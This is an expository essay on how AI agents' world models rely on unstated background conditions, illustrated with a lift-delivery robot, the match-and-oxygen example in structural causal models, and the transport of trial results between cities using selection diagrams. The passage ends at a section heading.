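# Making Background Assumptions Explicit in AI Agents' World Models

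## What an agent's world model leaves unsaid

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that selects actions in pursuit of an objective, based on what it observes. Many agents predict what each available action would lead to and take the one with the best expected result. Whatever makes these predictions is the agent's world model. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce the idea to predicting an environment's next state from its current state and an action. They add that usage varies between fields. A computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its video frames look, while a researcher in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, asks whether it improves performance at the task. The broadest usage suits a discussion of assumptions best. It covers whatever an agent uses to predict what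 will follow from its actions, whether someone wrote it out or it is implicit in the agent's behaviour.

Suppose a robot delivers parcels between the floors of an office building. Its world model includes the rule that pressing the call button brings the lift. The rule works day after day, but it doesn't mention the mains electricity that drives the lift. Mains power is a background condition of this model, which means that the model's predictions depend on it but the model treats it as fixed or doesn't mention it. If the power fails, the model still predicts that a lift will come, so the robot presses the button and waits.

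In an office the result is a late parcel, but other cases could be more serious. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), predictions guide decisions in the physical world, so an inaccurate one can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

### The lift as a structural causal model

One standard way of writing the robot's rule down is a structural causal model. It consists of a set of variables and, for each variable that the model explains, an equation that sets its value from the values of the others. Five variables are enough for the lift, and each has the same range, 0 or 1:

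- P: the robot has a parcel for an upper floor (1) or has none (0)
- H: someone is holding the lift on another floor (1) or nobody is (0)
- B: the call button is down (1) or up (0)
- L: the lift comes (1) or does not (0)
- D: the parcel reaches its floor (1) or does not (0)

Three equations connect them:

- B = P
- L = B × (1 − H)
- D = L × P

P and H are exogenous variables, so their values come from outside the model. B, L and D are endogenous, so the equations set their values. With a parcel aboard and nobody holding the lift (P = 1, H = 0), the equations give B = 1, then L = 1, then D = 1. If someone is holding the lift (H = 1), the robot still presses the button (B = 1), but L and D are 0.

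*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) defines a causal model in general as a pair M = (S, F). The signature S = (U, V, R) lists the exogenous variables U, the endogenous variables V and the range R of each variable. F contains one function for each endogenous variable, which computes that variable's value from the values of all the other variables. The equals sign in these equations therefore assigns the value on its right to the variable on its left, as in a computer program. If the equations contain no loops, as in the lift model, the exogenous values determine all the others, and solving the equations in order gives the result.

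An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual equation and leaving the other equations unchanged. Suppose the robot has no parcel and a passer-by presses the button anyway. To represent this, the modeller replaces B = P with B = 1. The lift comes (L = 1), no delivery follows (D = 0), and P remains 0 because pressing the button does not give the robot a parcel. Someone who only saw the button pressed, with B = P still in place, would instead conclude that P = 1. A robot that plans with the model treats its own options as interventions. It solves for L and D with B set to 1, does the same with B set to 0, and compares the results.

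None of the five variables or three equations refers to electricity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill to explain the convention for such omissions, which is that a modeller takes whatever the model does not represent to be fixed at values that make the equations appropriate. Someone holding the lift hinders the delivery, but H has a value for that, so the model predicts the outcome correctly, whereas it has no value to represent a power cut.

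The modeller chooses which features to represent as variables. *What caused what?* (2017), a study of how to measure the causes of an event, gives an example with four voters, one of whom always votes no. The analyst can treat this voter's vote as a variable and consider what would have happened if he had voted yes, or treat it as a fixed background condition. Fixing his vote preserves the causal links from the other three votes but makes them stronger. Halpern and Pearl accept that judgments about causes depend on the choice of model in this way, and consider it a merit because people then have to argue about which model represents the world better.

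### Why the omission does no harm at first

No agent's world model could include everything. Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis" (2024), restated in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, so it can neither perceive the whole state of the world nor represent the best action for every state. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the hypothesis by describing the agent as a program running inside its environment, much as a pattern of cells can compute inside Conway's Game of Life. The environment then has more capacity than any agent it contains, however large the agent is.

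That argument establishes that something must go. It does not explain the missing power supply, which would have cost the robot a single extra bit. The designer left it out because in ordinary use it never varied. To see why this was a sensible decision, add a variable E for mains power (1 for on, 0 for off) and lengthen the equation for the lift:

- L = B × (1 − H) × E

When E is 1, the last factor disappears and the old equation returns. Of the eight combinations of B, H and E, the two equations disagree only on the one where the button is pressed, nobody is holding the lift and the power is off. In a building whose power never fails, the short model is right about every press of the button and every intervention on it, so the robot would gain nothing from the longer one. But a log of ten thousand calls made with the power on fits both equations equally well, so the robot's experience contains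 no evidence of the dependence until a call fails because the power is off.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, produced this effect deliberately in models that had learned from data. Their platform lets a researcher change one feature of a simulated scene and leave the rest alone. They applied it to Push-T, a task where an agent has to push a block around a canvas. In the unaltered scene, planning succeeded in 50.8% of trials with either of two world models, LeWorldModel and PLDM. When the canvas colour was changed, success fell to 6% for both. Nobody had written down that these models' usefulness depended on the canvas colour, which has no effect on the physics of pushing. Success with a third model, DINO-WM, fell from 20% to 10%.

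Changing the agent's own shape cut success with LeWorldModel to 26% but left success with PLDM unchanged at 52%. So a feature of the world can be a background condition for one model and irrelevant to another trained for the same task. An engineer who replaces the model therefore has to draw up a new list of background conditions. These results come from one simulated task with a baseline success rate of only about half, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight, although the fall from 50.8% to 6% is hard to attribute to noise.

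### Written, learned and attributed models

The lift equations are written down, so anyone can read them to check whether they cover electricity. Few current agents have a world model that can be read this way. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) contrasts hand-programmed simulators, which are transparent but laborious to build and adapt, with models whose dynamics are stored in a neural network's parameters, which are more flexible but less explicit. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) instead counts a model as explicit if the agent can query it directly for future states, even if the agent learned the model from data. The first distinction matters more for background conditions, because an engineer can query a learned predictor about the result of any action and still find no statement in it about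 canvas colour.

Finding out what a learned model contains requires analyzing the network's internals. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose that a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, turns its internal state into a simplified description of the world. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network might represent the robot's position on a floor plan. Their criterion covers only the present state and leaves the effects of actions to later work, so it is less demanding than a criterion for a predictive model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, analyzed a network that earlier researchers had trained on simulated taxi rides through Manhattan. They could read 99.6% of the street intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy.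 However, the representations of the 4,516 intersections overlapped in a shared space, and the network tracked the taxi's position less well when a ride had already lasted at least 60 moves and its destination was still at least 20 moves away. Such states made up 0.1% of those in conditions like the training data and 5.4% of those in the test that exposed the errors. Good navigation thus depended on the background condition that the taxi was not still far from its destination late in the ride, and it took an analysis of the network's internals to identify that condition.

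Some models exist only in an observer's description. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that whenever a system keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. They apply the theorem to a doorstop, which has no internal states, so the beliefs an observer attributes to it never change, and the attribution is valid but trivial. A cheaper delivery robot might make no predictions and just have a wire from its parcel sensor to the finger that presses the button. An observer could still describe it as believing that the button brings the lift. Whether that belief takes mains power into account would then depend on the observer's description, and two observers could give different answers.

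An agent built on a large language model runs the model in a loop with memory, tools and control code, so it combines learned and written parts. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) divide the world model such an agent needs into seven components: facts about the domain, the preconditions and effects of tools, the dynamics of the environment, the agent's own abilities, other agents, the task, and cause and effect. They find that current systems scatter these components across prompts, network weights, memory stores, tools and controller code, where developers have trouble inspecting or updating them. General facts are stored in the weights and are partly unreliable, tool preconditions are written in ordinary prose, and the causal component is largely absent.

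If the delivery robot ran on such a system, it might have a tool description stating that a call brings the lift, weights encoding that lifts run on electricity, and a note in memory about tonight's planned power cut. Nothing would guarantee that the agent combined these pieces before pressing the button. Upreti and colleagues recommend moving the components into explicit structures that a program can query, and predict that agents with such structures will score better on the paper's criteria. Their analysis is conceptual, and they leave the benchmark that would test this prediction to future work.

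### Stating, checking and completeness

People easily confuse three questions about any background condition: whether it is written down, whether anyone tests that it holds, and whether anyone knows that the list of conditions is complete.

An engineer can state the lift's dependence on power in a minute, by adding "requires mains power" to the robot's manual or by putting E into the equation with a default value of 1. Neither change helps during a power cut. The longer equation would give the right answer if E were 0, but no sensor supplies that value, so E stays at 1 and the robot waits in front of a lift that isn't working. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, draws the same distinction for causal models in general, saying that writing one formalises and exposes a set of assumptions, while how far the model conforms to reality is a separate and difficult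 question.

So she fits a voltage sensor to the lift's supply, and the robot reads it before every call. The condition is now both stated and checked. The next morning a technician locks the lift on the third floor for maintenance and leaves the power on. The sensor reads normal, E is correctly 1, H is 0 because nobody is holding the lift, and the model wrongly predicts that the lift will come. Every condition on her list was met, but the list didn't include the maintenance lock. She can add it, and after the first fire drill she may learn that the alarm sends every lift to the ground floor. Before the drill she had never thought of that setting, which is different from being unsure whether it was active, and the sensors for the conditions she had listed could not have detected it.

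The robot can also detect problems without any list. A timer that raises an alert when no lift has come within two minutes responds to the power cut, the lock and the fire alarm alike. Because the timer checks only the prediction and not the conditions behind it, the alert comes after the robot has acted and does not identify the cause. Such an alert is tolerable when the robot is delivering a parcel, but useless when its action cannot be undone. In learned models, prediction error may also be a weak signal of failure. Maes and colleagues compared successful and failed plans for LeWorldModel and PLDM under four degrees of departure from the training data, with 256 trials in each, and found that the prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

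A list of conditions can be shown to be complete when someone made the whole world it describes. In a simulated building whose code brings the lift exactly when B = 1, H = 0 and E = 1, a programmer can read the code and confirm that no condition is missing. For the office lift, the engineer would need grounds to believe that her list covers everything that could stop it, and neither a working sensor nor a long record of successful deliveries provides them.

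## The match and the oxygen in causal models

Someone strikes a match and it lights. It could not have lit without oxygen in the air, yet most people would name the striking as the cause rather than the oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) notes an inclination to say that the oxygen merely enabled the striking to light the match. Oxygen plays the same role for the match as mains power does for the lift. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about such cases, and computer scientists who work with structural causal models have adopted this one. The match example needs only three variables, so it is easy to see each place in a model where a condition can go.

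This example differs from the lift because a person who asks what caused a fire is explaining a past event, whereas an agent is predicting a future one. The agent's prediction can be wrong because of a fact that would be too ordinary to mention in an explanation.

### Causes and mere conditions

John Stuart Mill thought that the ordinary practice of calling one antecedent the cause had no justification. He argued that an effect usually follows from several antecedents together, and that the real cause is all of them. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, quote his conclusion that nobody has a philosophical right to single one out. David Lewis, writing in 1973, called the practice "invidious discrimination" and declined to discuss its principles. The encyclopedia illustrates this attitude with scientists from Venus, whose atmosphere contains no oxygen. They might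 well name oxygen as the cause of the fire, and on the traditional view neither they nor we would be mistaken, because each group picks out whatever it finds noteworthy.

If that is right, an engineer can't learn what a system depends on from people's explanations of it, because they leave out whatever they expected. Mill's alternative of naming every antecedent doesn't help much either. Halpern and Pearl ask whether the causes of a forest fire include the oxygen, the dry wood and, as a deliberately absurd example, the Big Bang.

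Mill's answer isn't enough for courts, because they have to decide what caused a particular harm. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed treating abnormal conditions as causes and normal ones as background. Air in a kitchen is normal and a burning match is less so, so the match counts as the cause of the fire.

Experiments suggest that people do judge roughly this way. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a study by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups take them. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to take a message. On a scale from −3 to 3, subjects gave an average rating of 2.2 to the claim that Smith caused the problem and −1.2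 to the claim that the assistant did. A second team repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap, with averages of 4.05 for Smith and 2.51 for the assistant. When that team changed the story so that Smith was also allowed to take pens, Smith's average fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, even though the assistant's action was the same in both versions.

The two pens were equally necessary to the shortage in every version. The ratings changed because of a rule about who may take pens, though the rule has no bearing on how many are left. A list of conditions compiled from people's accounts of past failures would therefore probably contain too many broken rules and too few things that everyone was entitled to rely on.

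There is still a good defence of singling out the match. Halpern and Hitchcock cite an argument by Hitchcock and Knobe that people name causes to find something to correct. Someone who wants fewer kitchen fires can keep matches away from children but can't do much about the air. Psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggests that such judgments pick out dependences that carry over well to other situations. Both purposes are sensible, but they differ from predicting what happens when the air is missing.

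J. L. Mackie argued in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), and again in *The Cement of the Universe* (1974), that a causal claim presupposes a causal field, the range of cases being compared, within which the cause is supposed to make the difference. One of his examples is a man's skin cancer. If the field is the man's own life, the question is why he developed cancer now and not earlier, and exposure to radiation may be the answer. If the field is everyone who had the same exposure, the question is why he developed it and the others didn't, and radiation can't be the answer because they were all exposed to it.

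Oxygen is always present when matches are struck in ordinary kitchens, so within that causal field it never distinguishes the matches that light from those that don't. It does in a field of matches struck in laboratory chambers, some containing air and some not. A causal field therefore specifies where a claim applies, which is what the engineer wants from her list of background conditions. But naming a field doesn't identify what its cases have in common. Ordinary kitchens share oxygen, moderate humidity, still air and no doubt several things that nobody has noticed. The engineer can name the field and still not know what to measure to find out whether a new room belongs to it.

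### Oxygen as a variable

Halpern and Hitchcock's model of the case, slightly adapted, has three variables:

- M: someone strikes the match (1) or nobody does (0)
- O: oxygen is present (1) or absent (0)
- F: there is a fire (1) or there is none (0)

The equation for the fire is F = min(M, O), so F takes the smaller of the two values.

| M | O | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
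| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose first that O is endogenous. The model then needs an equation for O, for instance one that copies its value from an exogenous variable describing the room. The modeller can override that equation by setting O to 0, which represents pumping the air out. F is then 0 even if M = 1. An agent with this model can predict that a match struck in a vacuum won't light, and can work out that removing the air would prevent a fire.

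We can also use the model to identify causes. F would have been 0 if either M or O had been 0. On Halpern and Pearl's definition, this is enough to make both the match and the oxygen causes of the fire. The two have the same status in the model, as Mill thought they should.

Alternatively O can be exogenous. Halpern and Pearl suggest this for a forest fire when the modeller wants to take the oxygen and the dryness of the wood for granted. The values are the same, but O now belongs to the given situation, so it is natural to arrange them by situation:

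| | F if oxygen is given as present | F if oxygen is given as absent |
|---|---|---|
| M = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M = 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that models oxygen as exogenous will still predict correctly that the match won't light if it learns that the room contains no oxygen. But it can't treat oxygen as something to change, because interventions in this framework apply only to endogenous variables. Oxygen also can't be a cause of the fire. Halpern (2008) explains in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that the definition of causality allows only endogenous variables to cause anything or be caused. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2018) observes that lawyers consider the distinction between causes and conditions important but do not seem to have formalized it carefully. He suggests that one way to formalize it is to treat conditions as exogenous and potential causes as endogenous.

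Whether the oxygen is really set from outside the model depends on what the agent does. Suppose a robot strikes one match after another in a small sealed chamber. Each flame uses up some of the oxygen, but the model has no equation leading from F back to O. Unless the robot measures the oxygen again, it will predict the twentieth flame exactly as it predicted the first, even though its own actions have made the background condition stop holding.

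A background condition can also change how causes combine, rather than just switching an effect on or off. In Halpern's 2018 version of the forest fire, one component of the exogenous variable determines how lightning and a dropped match combine. The equation for the fire takes the larger of their two values if either is enough to start it, and the smaller if the fire needs both, as it might when the wood is wet. A modeller who had only seen dry forests would have the right variables for lightning, match and fire but would connect them wrongly for a wet forest.

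Halpern and Hitchcock also mention that a modeller who would rather not list every condition can use a single variable W, which is 1 if a match would start a fire under the current conditions and 0 if it would not. The equation becomes F = min(M, W). This model is complete by definition, since W covers oxygen, dryness, wind and anything else that matters. But nobody can build a sensor for W without first knowing what it covers. The only sure way to find its value is to strike the match, and by then the prediction is no longer needed.

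### Oxygen in the equation

The shortest model has no variable for oxygen at all. Its only equation is F = M.

| M | F in the model | F in air | F without oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This model can predict what happens if someone strikes the match, and it can identify the match as a cause of the fire. It cannot represent questions about oxygen, so it predicts a fire even when oxygen is absent, just as the lift model predicts a lift during a power cut.

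Halpern observes in his 2008 paper that the exogenous variables in a causal model hold part of the background that a modeller takes for granted, but other background assumptions are in the equations. His example contains both kinds. He represents the dryness of the wood with a variable, D, and writes an equation by which the wood burns if someone has lit a match and the wood is dry. That equation is correct only where there is enough oxygen, which has no variable. He adds that oxygen might well need its own variable in an analysis of fires on Mount Everest.

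An engineer auditing the model F = M could confirm that a sensor reads every variable accurately and find nothing wrong. The assumption about oxygen is in the bottom row of the table, where F is 1 when M is 1. To find it, she would have to ask what else must be true for each entry to be correct, and the model doesn't record those conditions.

Whether F = M is false depends on how one reads it. Halpern and Hitchcock build conditions of this sort into their forest-fire equations. They explain that they don't claim that a dropped match always starts a fire, only that it would in the actual conditions. On that reading, F = M is true of this kitchen today. But the equation doesn't state that restriction, so an agent that takes it into another room can't tell from the equation whether it still applies.

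An assumption in the equations can also undermine backup plans. Modellers often assume that each equation in a model can fail while the others hold, a property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses as modularity. Suppose an agent carries two matches, and its model has the equation F₁ = M₁ for one and F₂ = M₂ for the other. One match can get wet while the other stays dry, so the equations can fail separately, and carrying a spare looks prudent. But in a room without oxygen, both equations fail together. The model has no variable to represent this dependence, and an agent that treats the two failures as independent will overestimate its chance of getting a light.

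### Ranking the world without oxygen

Neither of the two models with a variable for oxygen fully matches ordinary judgment. If O is endogenous, oxygen is as much a cause as the match, and if O is exogenous, oxygen can't be a cause even in circumstances where people would call it one. Halpern and Hitchcock want a model that allows either judgment, so they keep O endogenous, leave the equations alone and add a ranking of how normal different situations are.

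The starting point is Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause, which has three conditions. First, the cause and the effect must both have happened. Second, there must be some way of changing the cause that makes the effect disappear, if necessary while holding other variables at admissible values. Third, the cause must contain nothing superfluous. In the match example, changing either M or O alone is enough to make F equal 0.

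They call an assignment of values to the variables a "world". If the change produces a world in which the effect has disappeared in the required way, that world is a "witness" for the cause. Setting M to 0 gives the witness for the match, in which nobody strikes it, oxygen is present and there is no fire. Setting O to 0 gives the witness for oxygen, in which someone strikes the match in a room without oxygen and there is no fire.

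The addition is a normality ordering, ⪰, where s ⪰ s′ means that world s is at least as normal as world s′. The ordering is reflexive and transitive, but some pairs of worlds may not be comparable. Halpern and Hitchcock now require a witness to be at least as normal as the actual world. They present this requirement as a formal version of an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who found that when people imagine an event undone, they tend to change what was exceptional about it and leave the routine parts alone.

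| World (M, O, F) | Role | Compared with the actual world |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | Witness for the match | At least as normal |
| (1, 1, 1) | Actual world | The same |
| (1, 0, 0) | Witness for oxygen | Strictly less normal |

A kitchen where nobody strikes a match is at least as normal as one where somebody does, so the match can count as a cause of the fire. A kitchen without oxygen is much less normal than the actual one, so its world can't serve as a witness. Oxygen has no other witness and is therefore not a cause. In a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen, the world without oxygen is not less normal than the actual one, and the presence of oxygen can count as a cause of the fire.

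Jonathan Livengood suggested to Halpern and Hitchcock that even in the chamber the match may be the primary cause, because the match changes its state while the oxygen is simply present. They replied that one could treat a system's initial state as its normal state, which restores the original ordering, and that they aim to provide a framework, not to settle which ordering is right.

For an agent, the method's limits matter more than this dispute. The ranking changes only which conditions count as causes, not what the model predicts. Halpern and Hitchcock state that the equations alone determine what would happen under an intervention, so their ranked model gives the same values as the unranked one with O endogenous. If O is 0, both predict no fire.

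The oxygen variable can still be useful when the match fails to light. Suppose someone strikes the match but there is no oxygen, so the actual world is (1, 0, 0). Restoring the oxygen gives (1, 1, 1), a more normal world in which there is a fire. Under the definition, the lack of oxygen is therefore a cause of the failure. Striking the match is not, because without oxygen F is 0 whether or not anyone strikes it, and with oxygen striking it produces the fire. So the ordering that leaves oxygen out of the explanation of an ordinary fire includes its absence in the explanation of a failed match, which is when a repairer needs it. The model F = M can't explain the failure, because a struck match that doesn't light contradicts its only equation and the model has no other variable that could be the cause.

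However, the method requires the model to already have a variable for oxygen. The framework describes worlds in terms of the model's variables, so nobody can rank a world as abnormal if the model cannot describe it. Normality orderings therefore help only with conditions that the model already represents.

### Choosing the variables

Everything so far has depended on where the modeller puts oxygen. Critics can fairly object that a theory of causes should not leave this decision open, and defenders of the theory largely admit that it does. Halpern and Pearl offer no general theory of how to choose the variables. They write that deciding which model is right, or which of two is better, is not always straightforward, and that these decisions are often central to finding actual causes in the real world. Halpern adds in 2008 that the formalism can make the differences between models precise but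 has no technique for settling disputes between them.

Different models can often reach the same verdict, which shows this freedom clearly. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss an assassin who decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard who puts in an antidote anyway. The victim survives if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard acts. These equations have the same form as those for a forest that burns if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match. When lightning and match both occur, people readily call both of them causes, but most don't think that the antidote saved the victim. Equations of the same form can't give different answers by themselves, so the model needs something more. One solution is to rank worlds by how normal they are. The witness for the antidote is a world with poison and no antidote. It is more normal than the actual world in lacking the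 antidote but less normal in containing poison, so the two worlds can't be ranked against each other and the antidote doesn't count as a cause. In a footnote, Halpern and Hitchcock give another solution, which they call arguably preferable. It leaves out normality and adds a variable for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison. There was no poison to neutralize, so the original definition no longer counts the antidote as a cause.

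Halpern's 2018 paper has a case closer to the oxygen. Billy is ill in a hospital with 100 doctors, and the one doctor assigned to him forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have given him the medicine, yet it seems wrong to say that each of them caused his continued illness. The modeller can either leave these doctors out or include them all and rank the actual world as more normal than one where an unassigned doctor treats Billy. In both models, only the assigned doctor counts as a cause. But only the larger model can be used to work out what would happen if another doctor stepped in, which a hospital would need to know to prevent the next such failure.

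Halpern acknowledges the worry that ranking lets a modeller reject any causal claim she dislikes by placing all of its witnesses below the actual world. He answers that research on human judgment narrows the choice of ranking by pointing to frequency, morality and convention, and that the law often supplies the relevant norm. A court can judge a broken seat belt a cause of a death if the belt fell short of the legal standard, but blames the circumstances of the accident if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force. Halpern's reply is reasonable for responsibility but doesn't carry over to prediction, because an agent predicting what will happen in a crash needs to know the force at which a belt breaks, even if the belt meets the standard.

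When a model is used for prediction, the choice of variables is not arbitrary if an experiment can test it. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that judgments about actual causes depend partly on norms and purposes, but they consider causal structure objective. They argue that once someone has chosen a suitable set of variables, there is a fact about which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions. An engineer can therefore decide between F = M and F = min(M, O) by removing the air from a chamber, striking a match and seeing which equation predicts the result. But she will run this test only if she already suspects that oxygen, the variable missing from F = M, might matter.

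An agent may not think of a background condition from observation alone, because a condition can matter without playing any part in what happens. The encyclopedia describes a room with two bulbs and a switch that sends power to one or the other. Filipa flips the switch to the right and the right bulb comes on. Her action seems to be a cause of the light only if the left bulb is dead, because otherwise the room would have been lit anyway. Let S be 1 when the switch points right and 0 when it points left, and let K be 1 if the left bulb works and 0 otherwise. Provided that the power is on and the right bulb works, the light in the room is I = max(S, (1 − S) × K). With S = 1, I is 1 whatever K is, so somebody who watched the room with the switch to the right would learn nothing about K. An agent deciding whether to flip the switch has to predict what happens under both settings, so it also depends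 on conditions that matter only under the setting it doesn't choose.

James Woodward's notion of stability is a way to compare causal relations without first dividing everything into causes and conditions. In *Causation in Biology* (2010), he calls a relation stable to the extent that it would still hold if the background circumstances were different. Stability suits an agent's needs better than normality does because it concerns what would happen rather than what deserves mention. Fire's dependence on a struck match is fairly stable across kitchens but would be much less stable across the rooms of a space station, some of which might have no air.

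Stability tends to fall as a chain of events grows longer. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a match aboard a ship ignites a cask of rum, the fire destroys the ship, the insurer suffers a loss and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. Each step needs one further condition: rum near the match, more flammable material near the rum, insurance with that company and an executive who is already unstable. Each of the four conditions can be present or absent, so there are 16 possible backgrounds. The suicide depends on the match only in the one where all four are present. It depends on the insurer's loss in eight, since the executive's instability is the only condition still needed. Halpern and Hitchcock use the example to explain why people hesitate to call the match a cause of the death. An agent's multi-step plan has the same structure, with each step adding conditions that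 have to hold for the final result.

The count of one in 16 weights every background equally, which is crude because some are far more common than others. It also includes only the conditions the modeller has named. If the ship carried a sprinkler system that was switched off that day, the suicide would depend on the match in one background out of 32, but the model with four conditions would still give one in 16.

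## Carrying a causal result from one city to another

Researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and find out how many patients recover with a new treatment. Health officials in New York want to know how many would recover there. They can't run their own trial, but they have records of who lives in the city, who already takes the treatment and who recovers. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) use this example in *External Validity* to introduce transportability, which they define as a licence to transfer causal effects learned in experiments to a population that researchers can only observe.

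The trial's result depends on conditions in Los Angeles that nobody had to mention while all the patients lived there, much as the match equation F = M depended on the air in the kitchen. Transportability is specifically about applying a result in a new place, and it requires the modeller to declare beforehand where the two places may differ.

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that earlier writing consisted mainly of "threats", or explanations of what could go wrong, and rarely gave conditions under which a transfer would be justified. They suggest that researchers avoid explicit assumptions because these invite readers to criticize them and think of ways they could fail. An engineer trying to find a model's background conditions has good reason to write assumptions down, because that kind of criticism helps to find them.

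### Drawing the possible differences

The example has three variables: a person's age group (Z), whether the person takes the treatment (X), and whether the person recovers (Y). A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it. Older people seek treatment more often (Z → X), and both age and treatment affect recovery (Z → Y and X → Y). Hidden factors, such as how ill a patient already feels, may influence both X and Y.

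To compare the cities, the modeller starts with a causal diagram that both share. Let M be the structural causal model for Los Angeles and M* the one for New York. For each variable whose equation or distribution of exogenous influences might differ between M and M*, she adds a selection node S, usually drawn as a square, with an arrow into that variable. The result is a selection diagram. She can add a node without evidence of a difference, but if she leaves one out, she assumes that the mechanism is the same in both cities.

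You can add a selection node without knowing what causes the difference between two settings. The arrow from S to Z, for example, stands for whatever makes one city's population older than the other's. Similarly, someone who has never thought of oxygen could add a selection node pointing to F before using the model F = M in another room. Like the catch-all variable W in the match example, this node covers conditions that nobody has listed, but it doesn't need a sensor because it only marks that the equation may not hold in the new room.

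### Reweighting by age

Suppose that New York's population is older and the modeller believes that nothing else relevant differs. Her diagram then has a single selection node, with an arrow into Z. Write P for probabilities in Los Angeles, P* for probabilities in New York, and P(y | do(x)) for the probability of outcome y if everyone received treatment x. She can work out P*(y | do(x)) in three steps:

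1. Split the New York population by age: P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x)).
2. Replace P*(z | do(x)) with P*(z), because giving people a treatment doesn't change their age.
3. Replace P*(y | do(x), z) with P(y | do(x), z), the result for the same age group in Los Angeles. In this diagram, S affects recovery only through age. If she knows a patient's age and sets the treatment from outside, the patient's city gives her no further information about recovery.

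This gives the transport formula:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first factor comes from the trial and the second from New York's population records. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 80% of young patients and 40% of old patients recover under treatment.

| City | Young | Old | Recovery if everyone takes the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 |
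| New York | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48 |

If the officials used the trial's figure of 0.60 without adjusting it, they would overestimate recovery in New York by 12 percentage points, even though people of the same age respond the same way in both cities.

Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that demographers have reweighted figures like this for about a century. They add an account of when reweighting is correct, and they change the example slightly to show that it can go wrong. Suppose neither city recorded age, but both recorded language skill, which tends to rise with age and has no effect on treatment or recovery. To keep the same invented numbers, let every old person in Los Angeles be highly skilled and every young person less skilled. The recovery rate in the trial is then 0.4 for the highly skilled and 0.8 for the rest. In New York, 80% of people are highly skilled.

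If this is because New York is older, the answer is still 0.48. But the two cities might have the same age mix, half young, with New Yorkers acquiring the skill earlier in life. Then the answer is 0.60, and reweighting by skill gives the wrong result. The selection node points to age in the first case and to skill in the second. A survey of language skill would show 80% in either case, so the modeller has to know from some other source why the cities differ.

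### When recovery itself may differ

New York might have better aftercare, or a different strain of the disease. In either case the modeller has to point a selection node at Y, and the third step of the derivation fails, because the city can now affect recovery among people of the same age who receive the same treatment. Suppose the recovery rate under treatment stayed at 0.8 for young New Yorkers. If 0.2 of the old recovered under treatment, the city's rate would be 0.32. If 0.6 of the old recovered, it would be 0.64. The officials can't determine from the Los Angeles trial which figure is right.

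City officials can sometimes estimate a treatment's effect from their own records. If age is the only thing that influences both who takes the treatment and who recovers, they can find the recovery rate among treated patients in each age group and weight those rates by the city's age distribution. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a case trivially transportable, because the officials don't need the Los Angeles trial to get the answer.

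Records are not enough to carry a result to another city if a hidden factor influences both treatment and recovery. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012) prove this in *Transportability of Causal Effects* with two models that agree on all the available data but disagree about the treatment's effect in New York. In a medical reading of their equations, half the people in each city have a hidden trait, and when people choose for themselves, those with the trait take the treatment and those without it don't. In both models, patients in Los Angeles recover only if they have the trait or take the treatment, but not both. So nobody in the city's ordinary records recovers, while in the trial, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients do.

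The two models differ only in New York:

- In one, the rule is reversed, and patients recover if treatment and trait match.
- In the other, everyone recovers regardless of treatment or trait.

New York's records look the same under both models. Everyone recovers, because people there also choose the treatment that matches their trait. But if the city treated everybody, half would recover under the first model and all would recover under the second. More records from New York or a larger trial in Los Angeles would not help the officials choose between the models. They would need an experiment in New York or a further assumption about how recovery works there.

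Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give a procedure that takes a selection diagram and either returns a transport formula or reports that none exists. They prove that the procedure is complete, meaning that it finds a formula whenever one follows from the diagram. If the diagram lacks a selection node it should have, the procedure can still return a formula, but that formula may be wrong.

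### What a missing node claims

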